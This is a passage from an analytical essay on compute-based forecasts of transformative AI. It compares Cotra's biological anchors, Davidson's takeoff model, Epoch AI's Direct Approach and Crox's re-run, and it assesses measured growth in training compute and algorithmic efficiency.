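Cotra's formula also predicts the compute needed for lesser abilities, so the anchors' differing predictions can be tested before transformative AI arrives. Her example was a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed that this takes feedback over an hour of play and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size. The neural-network formula then gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices, which is consistent with nobody having done it. If the formula instead used the number of parameters in a mouse's genome, the same skill would cost a little over $2 million. Researchers had tried and failed to produce such abilities, which Cotra took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

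The compute needed to train such a skill bears directly on R, and researchers can measure it before TAI exists. Developers had carried out training runs of 10^25 FLOP by 2023. If a run of that size targeted fast learning and still failed, that would be evidence for longer horizons or bigger models than Cotra assumed. The run would have to target that skill, because a model trained mostly on internet text could fail for reasons unrelated to H.

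To choose between the short and long horizons, a forecaster could look at whether training with quick feedback produces skills that work over much longer periods. Cotra cited OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, which played well with a training horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty. Its combat skills were excellent but its long-term strategy was mediocre, so the example supports both sides a little. If a model that got feedback over minutes could manage projects lasting months, the long-horizon anchor would be much less appealing.

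By 2020 there was already evidence against using the evolution anchor as a central estimate. On Cotra's figures, training AlphaStar used less compute than one second of evolution. If human engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny jellyfish-like creatures. Cotra therefore used evolution mostly as a ceiling, giving a 90 percent chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. Little in the next few years could test that ceiling, because it is about 12 orders of magnitude above present effective compute.

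### Davidson's requirement and the effective FLOP gap

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gave a median of 10^36 FLOP for AGI. He gives the figure in 2020 algorithms in the text but in 2022 algorithms in the online version of his model. The earlier year is the better reading, because he says he used the same distribution of requirements as Cotra and defines the requirement as what experts in 2020 could have trained after two to five years of experimenting with that much compute. The choice matters little, since software efficiency in his model doubles about every 2.5 years, and two years of progress therefore changes the figure by only about a quarter of an order of magnitude.

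The figure comes largely from Cotra's anchors, so it isn't an independent estimate of R. Davidson added the effective FLOP gap between the 20 percent mark and AGI. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, the percentages weight each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020, and AI can "readily" do a task if adapting a workplace to the AI would be profitable and take less than a year. With a gap of 4 OOM, the 20 percent mark falls at 10^32 FLOP. The mark for the first 1 percent or so of tasks is about 2 OOM lower, near 10^30.

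Davidson combined several considerations to get his 4 OOM:

- The gap has to fit between current AI and AGI. He thought that a model with 10^27 FLOP would still fall short of 20 percent, which leaves less than 9 OOM.
- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. He guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or 5 OOM.
- A 10 percent larger human brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. By what he called a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times larger would gain 120 points, enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, so this suggests 2 OOM.
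- If AI can do the first 20 percent of tasks with feedback over seconds but needs feedback over months for the rest, the gap is more than 5 OOM.
- Companies may find it so awkward to automate only part of a job that AI must be nearly able to do the whole job before they bother. This points to a smaller gap.

He considered a gap of 1 to 8 OOM plausible. In his simulations the median gap was lower, at about 3.3 OOM, because a low AGI requirement rules out a large gap.

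In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of his reviewers objects to much of this, rating the problem as severe and calling the gap probably the most important input to the model. The gap is supposed to compare the easiest economically useful task for an AI with the hardest. Evidence about how performance improves within one domain, such as the compute needed to go from beginner to champion at Go, doesn't measure this. It can overstate the gap, because beginner-level Go isn't economically useful. It can also understate the gap, because some whole domains are far harder for AI than others, and AI had passed the best humans in some fields before it had begun to compete in others.

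The reviewer also thought Davidson had averaged numbers that he should have treated as minimums. Language benchmarks differ by about 4 OOM in the compute needed to solve them, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do, so the true gap is probably larger than 4 OOM. The IQ comparison also gives a minimum, but a looser one. If one line of evidence implies at least 2 OOM and another at least 4, the combined answer is at least 4, not the average of 3. This seems right, so Davidson's central value may be too low even on his own evidence. The reviewer still expected a faster transition than Davidson did, because a new algorithmic trick might make the whole calculation irrelevant.

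AI could reach the 20 percent mark years before AGI. Davidson valued that level of automation at about $10 trillion a year if companies deployed the AI wherever it was profitable. If AI reached the mark at 10^29 FLOP, three OOM less than expected, his central gap would put AGI at 10^33. But his range for the gap runs from 1 to 8 OOM, so even if forecasters knew exactly how much compute the 20 percent mark took, the AGI requirement could lie anywhere from 10^30 to 10^37 FLOP, a range of 7 OOM.

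Estimating the gap from earlier milestones, such as the compute separating 1 percent from 20 percent, relies on an assumption about how the two distances are related. The model's code sets the lower distance to half the upper one, and one critic who went through the code found that this leads to odd results. Making the last tasks 3 OOM harder while holding the 20 percent mark fixed makes the first tasks easier, and in the model, AI then automates 6 percent of tasks about 2.5 years sooner. There is no obvious reason why the difficulty of the hardest tasks should affect the difficulty of the easiest ones in this way.

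### From a scaling law to an upper bound

The Direct Approach, which Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed at Epoch AI, does without biology. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how surprised it is on average by the token that comes next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, since people don't write predictably. The calculation uses a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

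loss = minimum loss + 306 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Everything above the minimum is excess loss, and this determines how easily a judge can tell the model's text from a person's.

Suppose the excess loss is 0.01 in natural-log units. An ideal statistical judge then gains about 0.01 units of evidence from each token. Odds of ten to one correspond to 2.3 units, so the judge needs about 230 tokens to reach them. Epoch AI's median guess is that human judges need 53 times as much text, or about 12,000 tokens.

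Epoch AI assumed that the imitation must hold up for 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value near 21,000, based on the length of a scientific paper. It reasoned that if an expert could not tell a model's research papers from real ones over that length, the model could probably do the research. If human judges need 21,000 tokens to tell the difference, an ideal judge needs about 400, and the excess loss must be about 0.006. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP for N parameters and D training tokens. With these central values and 2023 algorithms, the combination of N and D that reaches this loss with the least compute takes about 10^34 FLOP.

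This is a soft upper bound, because imitating experts word for word probably takes more compute than automating their work requires. Epoch AI allowed for this by shrinking the number of orders of magnitude between each estimate and 10^25 FLOP to five sevenths, a fraction that doesn't come from the scaling law. This adjustment turns 10^34 FLOP into a little over 10^31.

The estimate is extremely sensitive to the human inputs. Under this scaling law, the required compute rises with roughly the 6.5th power of the length of text, so a tenfold change in how much text a human judge needs shifts the threshold by 6.5 OOM before the shrinking. In Epoch AI's staff poll, the 15th to 85th percentile range for the human slowdown was about 10 to 290, which alone corresponds to nearly 10 OOM. Although the scaling law comes from careful experiments, most of the width of the threshold distribution comes from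 the poll.

For the same reason, a fairly cheap experiment could be very informative. Researchers could give expert judges text from a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and count the tokens they need to identify it. The model would have to be trained only to predict text, since the further training that chat assistants receive changes their style. The formula gives such a model an excess loss of about 0.14, so a human judge with the median slowdown should need around 900 tokens. If the judges needed 9,000, the slowdown would be 530 and the threshold would fall by 6.5 OOM, or about 4.6 after the shrinking. Epoch AI said in 2023 that it had no reliable data of this kind.

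The scaling law can also be tested. The threshold estimate depends on the law holding as excess loss falls from 0.14 to 0.006, and Epoch AI notes that the law was derived from internet text, not scientific writing. Each larger training run shows whether loss still follows the curve, so a new model does provide evidence about R, but only to people who can see its loss figures, which companies have little reason to publish.

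A reader objected that the tool's distribution peaked at about 10^35 FLOP, 10 OOM beyond GPT-4, and suggested 4 OOM beyond GPT-4, or about 10^29, because that was roughly the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Barnett replied that his own estimate was centred on 10^32 FLOP in 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOM. He added that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was plausibly closer to 3 OOM in effective compute, so his median was only about 2.3 such steps away. Both knew the same models and training figures, but they disagreed about how many more steps of that size would be enough, and neither had a measurement that could settle it.

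### The objection to biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in an essay that Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews. He argued, among other things, that people have rarely predicted a technology correctly by working out when some low-level quantity would match its counterpart in an animal. Moravec, for example, wrongly predicted AGI by 2010 this way.

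The deeper objection to a threshold in 2020 FLOP is that it only makes sense if more compute can make up for a shortage of good algorithmic ideas at some reasonable exchange rate. One challenge, reproduced in the collection *Bio Anchors*, is to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo used but only the technology of 2006. That multiple is three or four doublings, about the gain from a decade of algorithmic progress at a rate within the range Cotra assumed. In 2006 researchers were only just learning how to train networks with many layers, and 16 times the compute seems very unlikely to have made up for this.

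Davidson's reviewer made a similar point with a numerical example. Droppo and Elibol had found in 2021 that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, improve faster with compute than the older LSTM networks do, so their advantage grows with the size of the training run. Researchers who measure that advantage at 10^24 FLOP and apply it at 10^36 understate it by a factor of about 150. Three such advances before AGI would raise the error to a factor of several million. On this account, effective compute is a poor unit for long extrapolations. The requirement R might be enormous, or might not exist, when measured in 2020 algorithms, even if it is modest in the algorithms of ten years later.

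Cotra's framework partly addresses this. Her anchors refer to what researchers could do within a few years of 2020, and she let requirements fall as algorithms improved, so she doesn't need an exact exchange rate for the distant past. She also based her adjustments on how human inventions compare with natural ones, which is at least some evidence that such comparisons are accurate to within a few OOM. Epoch AI suggests reading the result as a soft upper bound, since training one huge model is an unusually brute-force way to build TAI. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the method on his blog, Cold Takes, as the best available way to get a best guess, and argued that its real use was "bounding, not pinpointing" timelines. He thinks the world will probably reach some of the most extreme compute levels in Cotra's report this century, and that this is strong evidence that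 TAI is feasible by then.

That defence is fairly convincing about the ceiling, but it depends on input growth. Barnett pointed out that the extreme levels come within reach this century mainly because Cotra assumed hardware prices would fall quickly, and that under her own conservative settings developers don't get very close to the evolution anchor by 2100. Anyone who makes this defence also concedes much of Yudkowsky's point, because a bound at 10^41 FLOP doesn't help someone decide whether the threshold is 3 or 10 OOM away.

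The failure of Cotra's date does not settle the argument either. Astral Codex Ten judged her forecast about twenty years too late, mainly because of the growth rate, but found her premises impressively accurate. The date would have been late whether the anchors were good or bad. A better test of Yudkowsky's objection would be an algorithmic advance that let a model do much more valuable work with the same training compute, a gain beyond what the steady trend in efficiency would have predicted. Davidson's reviewer thought that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, was already such an advance.

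## Measured input growth and what it did to two older forecasts

Forecasters can check the growth rate g against records, but not the threshold R. By 2026 they had about six years of data, and growth had been faster than either Cotra or Davidson assumed. Using the measured rate in Cotra's forecast, with her threshold unchanged, brings her date forward by about ten years. This is evidence that the growth rate matters as well as the threshold. Davidson's forecast is less clear evidence, because the person who updated his model also lowered the threshold.

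### Compute, money and chips

Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), the most complete public record, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM a year. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49 percent a year. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, which is consistent with the fivefold growth in compute. Measured in OOM, bigger budgets account for about three quarters of that growth and cheaper computation for the rest.

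There is little dispute about this part of g. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6 for the fivefold figure, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 4.5 for notable training runs since 2010. If algorithms improve threefold a year, fourfold rather than sixfold growth lengthens the wait by about five months when the threshold is 3 OOM away and about 16 months when it is 10 OOM away.

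Chip prices are less regular. Performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to more than half of new spending. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, which would have looked too optimistic in early 2024. Over the whole period since 2023, performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, faster than she assumed. But a few years with one change of chip generation are weak evidence for a trend that she extended for 50 years.

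### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers disagree much more about how fast algorithms improve. Cotra's image-recognition measurement shows a 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. For language models, most forecasters have used threefold a year, from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises one co-author's best guess to tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The essay also accepts a serious criticism of the 2024 study, that it assumed every company's algorithms were equally good at any given time. Correcting that assumption might make the measured growth as much as nine times slower.

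Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different route. They combined scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability number, C, for each of 179 models, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a recipe. Only three such families had enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each, so the estimate of how much recent progress came from algorithms depends on twelve models. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of progress cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. Using the k from LLaMA 2 gives a factor of 4, and the k from LLaMA 3.1 gives about 20. With statistical error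 included, the range is 1 to 50.

How much this matters depends on where a forecaster's threshold comes from. If k is low, less of the past improvement came from compute and more from algorithms, so effective compute has grown faster, but any future capability is also more OOM away. Suppose a milestone requires 1.65 more units of C, or three years of progress at the frontier's recent pace. With LLaMA 2's k, the milestone is 3.6 OOM away and effective compute grows by about 1.3 OOM a year. With LLaMA 3.1's k, it is 6 OOM away and effective compute grows by about 2.1 OOM a year. Both give a little under three years. The errors cancel for a forecaster who finds R by extending the capability line, but not for one who takes R from the human brain.

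The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of a series of capability levels, the researcher identified the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold a year under a weighted average. The researcher expected a 20-fold drop the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

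These figures describe how quickly other developers can match an existing capability. Later developers can train on the output of a bigger model, a technique called distillation, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the bigger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT while using 3 percent of its training compute. Whoever trains the first transformative model will have no stronger model to copy, so g should not include most of this gain.

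The method also relies on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that one comparison, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by an implausible factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

### Why the measured rate depends on the task

Efficiency gains depend on the task used to measure them. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra erred because researchers had already made the easy gains on the image-recognition benchmark, and the measured speed of progress can differ by a factor of ten between an easy task and a hard one. Cotra had instead expected faster progress on narrow benchmarks. Both effects may be real. Developers also tune models to benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is on other tasks.

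The gain from an innovation can also depend on the scale of training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in language-model training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and found a combined gain of less than 10-fold. Other innovations, drawn from published work, added less than another 10-fold. The rest seems to come from innovations that help more as training runs grow. For example, an LSTM, an older type of network, needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

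Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023 and could explain a gain of about 3,400-fold. Measured in OOM, 88 percent of that came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. They conclude that progress can look exponential or zero depending on the algorithm one starts from. Their largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, five OOM below the level they extrapolated to, so the result needs testing at larger scales.

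If they are right, the usual formula for g counts some growth twice, because it adds the growth of training compute to the growth of algorithmic efficiency as though the two were separate. If part of the measured efficiency gain appeared only because training runs got bigger, a slowdown in compute would slow the algorithmic gains too.

Most estimates also leave out post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to work out a trend. Anthropic has informally put the gain from post-training at threefold a year, without giving its reasoning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute grows more than 30-fold a year with that figure included, and a little over 10-fold without it.

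The disagreement affects where developers already are on Cotra's scale. The table starts from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, assumes that training compute has grown fivefold a year in the six years since, and adds different rates of algorithmic progress.

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Gain per year | Range | Growth of effective compute | Effective compute in 2026, 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
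| Image-recognition benchmark | 1.7-fold | none given | 8.5-fold a year | 4 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 2024 study of language models | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 15-fold a year | 10^30 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 30-fold a year | 7 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Best guess in the Epoch AI essay | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 50-fold a year | 2 × 10^33 FLOP |

At the bottom of the table, developers have already passed the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, 10^31 FLOP, and have nearly reached that of her genome anchor, but transformative AI has not arrived. A forecaster who accepts tenfold algorithmic progress must therefore either rule out most thresholds below about 10^33 FLOP or decide that gains on benchmarks overstate the gains for a transformative model. The second seems likelier, at least in part, for the reasons Cotra gave in 2020. Either way, a faster measured rate brings the date forward by less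 than the simple formula suggests, because it also means that developers have already passed more of the possible thresholds without producing transformative AI.

### Inputs that developers no longer disclose

The record of training compute has gaps for the newest models. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, so a newer and better model no longer implies a bigger training run. In mid-2026, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. None of the closed frontier models released in 2026 seems to have a public compute estimate.

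Public information about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, leaves wide uncertainty about its training compute. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained it on 100,000 graphics chips for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The article gives no FLOP figure. Under typical assumptions for Nvidia's H100 (10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 30 percent utilization), the total would be 2 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. With chips three times as fast, it would be 7 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

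If training compute had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run by then would have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. So either growth has slowed, or OpenAI used much more compute than the reported figures imply, or another company has privately done a larger run. The article's evidence isn't enough to tell which. Its cost estimate is only the number of chips multiplied by an hourly rental price of $2.50 to $3.50.

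This matters for the threshold as well as the growth rate. To extend the trend relating capability to effective compute, a forecaster needs to know both numbers for each new model. When Anthropic's Mythos did unusually well in early 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. If so, Mythos fit the existing trend and simply used more compute. If Anthropic used no more compute than expected, capability rises faster with compute than people thought, and any given capability is closer.

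Outsiders can still estimate how much compute each company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how much computing capacity five of the leading developers use for research, training and running their models. These estimates put an upper limit on the size of any one company's training run, but the actual run may be much smaller.

### Why growth may slow

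The past rate may not last. Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase in a company's computing capacity adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so growth slows as the stages get longer.

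In that analysis, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times would push the date to around 2035. The estimate assumes typical construction times, and some companies have built much faster, including xAI, which built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The delay applies to a company's total compute, not directly to its largest training run. Epoch AI thought companies could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their chips.

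That solution is temporary, as are others that training runs have benefited from. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that once they hold most of the supply, their growth will depend on total chip production. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

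Epoch AI's publications differ on when growth will slow, since its dashboard describes current trends as set to continue through 2030. If training compute grows fivefold a year for two more years and 2.5-fold a year after that, while algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a threshold 3 OOM away would take 2.7 years to reach instead of 2.6, and one 10 OOM away would take 10.7 years instead of 8.5. The slowdown therefore matters much more for long timelines than for short ones, which it would barely change. If algorithmic progress depends on compute, as Gundlach and colleagues think, it would delay the long timelines even further.

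### Cotra's date at the measured rate

Cotra's forecast is the clearest case of the growth rate mattering more than the threshold. Astral Codex Ten compares the growth that she and Davidson expected, about 3.6-fold a year in effective compute, with the 10.7-fold that Epoch AI's data showed for 2020 to 2025. The forecast covered about 12 OOM, from GPT-3 to the middle of her threshold distribution. At 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 OOM, that takes 22 years. At 10.7-fold, or 1.03 OOM, it takes 12. Starting in 2020, the milestone moves from about 2042 to about 2032. (Her published median was later still because she expected growth to slow.)

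She would have had to lower the threshold by about 5.5 OOM to move the date by the same ten years. That would put it near 3 × 10^29 FLOP, between her lifetime and short-horizon anchors, where she put little weight. Much of the criticism was about her anchors. But Astral Codex Ten notes that the extreme ones roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result.

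Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected gains of about 30 percent a year, but the measured rate was about 200 percent. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close, though she left out the growing length of training runs. Correcting only algorithmic progress cuts the 22 years to about 13, while correcting only the growth of physical compute cuts them to about 18. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

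Better use of the evidence available in 2020 would have closed only part of the gap. If she had used the 16-month halving time from image recognition without lengthening it, the wait would have been about 18 years, which closes less than four years of the ten-year gap. Closing the rest required measurements of language models that nobody had made yet.

This is a strong counterexample, but only the error in Cotra's growth rate is a matter of record. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so Astral Codex Ten calls her date about twenty years too late by comparing it with what forecasters believe now. If the true compute threshold turned out to be several orders of magnitude higher than hers, a date in the 2040s or 2050s could still be right, because her two mistakes would have offset each other.

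The case also depends on the distance left to the threshold in 2020, and that distance has since shrunk. At 10.7-fold a year, developers have covered about 6 of the 12 OOM, so the same standard deviation of 3 OOM in the threshold is now about half the remaining distance instead of a quarter. The growth rate would also have to be uncertain by about half to affect the forecast as much. It might be, given the spread of estimates for algorithmic progress, but better input records no longer have the clear advantage they had in 2020.

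### Davidson's model with new inputs and a new threshold

Astral Codex Ten took its growth comparison from John Crox, who re-ran Davidson's takeoff model in 2025 with newer data. Crox raised the model's growth in effective compute from what he put at about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's estimates for training compute and algorithms. He also cut the compute needed for full automation of the economy from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured in 2022 algorithms. He reported the effect of each change separately, so the two can be compared.

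| | Davidson's growth rates | Epoch AI's growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^36 FLOP | 2040 | late 2034 |
| Threshold of 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 | late 2028 |

The new growth rates alone bring full automation forward by five to six years, and the new threshold alone brings it forward by eight. Together they bring it forward by eleven to twelve years, which is less than the sum because lowering the threshold saves less time when effective compute is growing faster.

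Astral Codex Ten describes the re-run as Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers and says that it gives AGI in 2030, but Crox also lowered the threshold. Epoch AI's numbers alone move the model's forecast from 2040 only to late 2034, and the lower threshold accounts for the rest of the move to about 2030. Crox called the input update straightforward and the threshold change more debatable.

Under the simple formula, raising growth from 2.5-fold to 12-fold should cut the wait by more than half, but in the model the time from 2022 fell only from 18 years to about 13. One reason is that AI's contribution to research already shortens the slow-growth forecast. Another is probably the model's limit on the share of the world's AI compute that can go into one training run. Under Davidson's settings, that limit takes effect around 2029, after which physical compute grows only about 25 percent a year.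 Faster growth would reach the limit sooner.

The new threshold follows mainly from two judgements. Crox assumed that the best AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate 2.5 percent of AI research and development tasks. He then adopted Davidson's guess that going from 1 percent to full automation takes 6 OOM of effective compute, with 2 OOM to reach 20 percent and 4 OOM for the rest. On these assumptions, 2024 systems at about 10^27 FLOP have 5.3 of the 6 OOM still to go, so full automation requires 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The 10^27 figure was itself partly guesswork, because Meta had published enough about Llama 3.1 to calculate its training compute, but for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet he used the price of access as a rough guide to model size.

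Crox admitted that the 2.5 percent was hard to ground in data. He pointed to tests in which AI agents matched human researchers who had about four hours for a task, and to interviews in which researchers expected coding to drive early automation. He also calculated that 1 percent is worth roughly $400 to $500 a month for a researcher earning $500,000, and he suspected that researchers would pay more than that for AI tools. This shows that 1 percent is not absurdly high, but it doesn't help in choosing between 2.5 and 5 percent.

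The calculation also combines a 2.5 percent figure for AI research with Davidson's gap, which covers all economic tasks. In Davidson's model, AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI can do 20 percent of research tasks when it can do only 6 percent of all tasks. A system that does 2.5 percent of AI research would then do less than 2.5 percent of the economy's work, so the threshold for full automation would be higher than Crox's figure.

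His alternative scenarios show how much the two judgements can change R. In the aggressive scenario, 2024 systems automate 10 percent of research tasks and the gap is 4.5 OOM. In the conservative one, they automate 1 percent and the gap is 8 OOM.

| Scenario | AI research tasks automated by 2024 systems | Gap from 1% to 100% | Threshold for full automation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 OOM | about 2 × 10^29 FLOP | end of 2026 |
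| Central | 2.5% | 6 OOM | 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2027–28 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 OOM | 10^35 FLOP | 2035–36 |

The aggressive threshold is an estimate that assumes each doubling of the automated share takes the same number of OOM. The other two thresholds are Crox's. R varies by almost 6 OOM between the extremes, more than the 3.7 OOM by which Crox had lowered Davidson's figure. If the automated share stays at 2.5 percent and only the gap changes, a gap of 4.5 OOM gives a threshold of about 10^31 FLOP and a gap of 8 OOM gives about 10^34 FLOP.

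Crox also varied the growth of inputs between these scenarios, so the differences between the dates don't come from the threshold alone. The aggressive scenario kept growth at its recent pace, while the conservative one slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year. The aggressive date has almost arrived without full automation, which counts against that combination of assumptions. This is much weaker evidence about the central scenario, whose threshold is 3 OOM higher.

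A smaller gap can also make a forecast date either later or earlier, depending on which end of the gap the forecaster fixes. Davidson fixed the requirement for AGI, so a smaller gap meant that AI would start helping with research later, and the AGI date moved later. Crox fixed the level of automation in 2024, so a smaller gap meant that AGI was closer, and the date moved earlier.

Crox's approach lets evidence about current models affect the threshold, which input records can't do. If someone measured the automated share in 2024 and found 5 percent instead of 2.5, the threshold would fall by a little under 1 OOM. But changing the gap from 4.5 to 8 OOM has a bigger effect than any plausible correction to the share.

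### A tournament with questions only about inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 89 subject experts answered questions about catastrophic risks. Some questions matched inputs to Cotra's model, namely the price of computing hardware, spending on the largest AI experiment, and how much less compute researchers would need for the image-recognition benchmark that Cotra had used. The tournament had no question about how much compute a transformative model would need, so when Rose Hadshar and the institute compared the tournament with Cotra's forecast, they had to keep her distribution for that threshold and change only the inputs.

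Cotra's best-guess settings gave a 46 percent chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050. The superforecasters' inputs gave 35 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100, which moves the median from about 2050 to about 2090, mainly because they expected spending on training to grow very slowly. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2030 was about $100 million, and their high-end forecast was about $250 million. GPT-4 had already cost an estimated $50 million in 2022, and Infobae estimates that GPT-6 Astra cost at least $500 million.

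The superforecasters were more sceptical overall than their inputs implied. In the main tournament, their median probability that annual economic growth would exceed 15 percent at some point by 2100 was 2.75 percent, whereas their inputs gave a 60 percent chance of affordable compute. Affordable compute doesn't guarantee an economic boom, but hardware prices and budgets can't explain a gap that large. The superforecasters must have thought that the threshold was much higher than Cotra did, or doubted that compute was the main obstacle, but no question in the tournament distinguished between these explanations.

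One commenter on the comparison kept Cotra's inputs, replaced her threshold distribution with one he found more reasonable, and got a median of around 2030. He thought the tournament had not asked about the variable that mattered most. Others replied that for anyone who accepted Cotra's thresholds, the answers to the same questions moved the median by about 40 years. They also noted that the tournament's spending forecasts would delay even his date, though forecasters who shared his view of the threshold would probably have predicted higher spending. Asking the same people for both a threshold and a spending forecast would have shown whether those beliefs go together.

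## Benchmark scores and task horizons per unit of effective compute

The tournament left out the compute threshold for transformative AI, which people most often estimate from how much capability improves with each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. Extending that trend to a milestone is partly circular, because the result also depends on how much skill the milestone requires and whether further gains in skill become easier, and benchmark data have settled neither question.

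### Why effective compute needs a capability score

Researchers can count the FLOP in a training run without knowing what the model can do, but they define gains in algorithmic efficiency as the fall in the FLOP needed to reach the same capability. To say that algorithms improved threefold in a year, or to calculate effective compute, they first have to choose a score for judging when two models are equally capable.

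Suppose a company's new model scores 15 points higher on some index than last year's model and took 5 times as much training compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) more. Experiments on models that share a recipe suggest that each OOM of training compute adds 10 points, so the extra compute explains 7 of the 15 points. The company credits the other 8 to better algorithms and, at the same rate, counts them as another 0.8 OOM, for a total rise in effective compute of 1.5 OOM. Dividing 15 points by 1.5 OOM gives 10 points per OOM, the same rate the company used to convert the algorithmic gains into compute.

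A chart of capability against effective compute will show a straight line if whoever drew it used the same index for both axes and assumed a constant slope. The useful evidence comes from experiments on models trained with the same recipe, and there are few of those.

The estimated gain in efficiency also depends on the index used. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold annual gain using their combined benchmark index. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon and estimated a 3.5-fold annual gain, with a 95 percent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be noise.

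The AI Futures Project acknowledged in its August 2026 update that effective compute is meaningless without an underlying capability metric. It also called the idea that a single training compute figure determines capability "increasingly fraught". Its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default instead of effective compute.

### One scale for many benchmarks

ECI exists because benchmarks wear out. Developers' models go from near zero to near full marks on a typical benchmark within a year or two, so no single test can compare GPT-3 with GPT-5. The method behind the index, which Ho and colleagues published, assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

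score = σ(α × (C − D))

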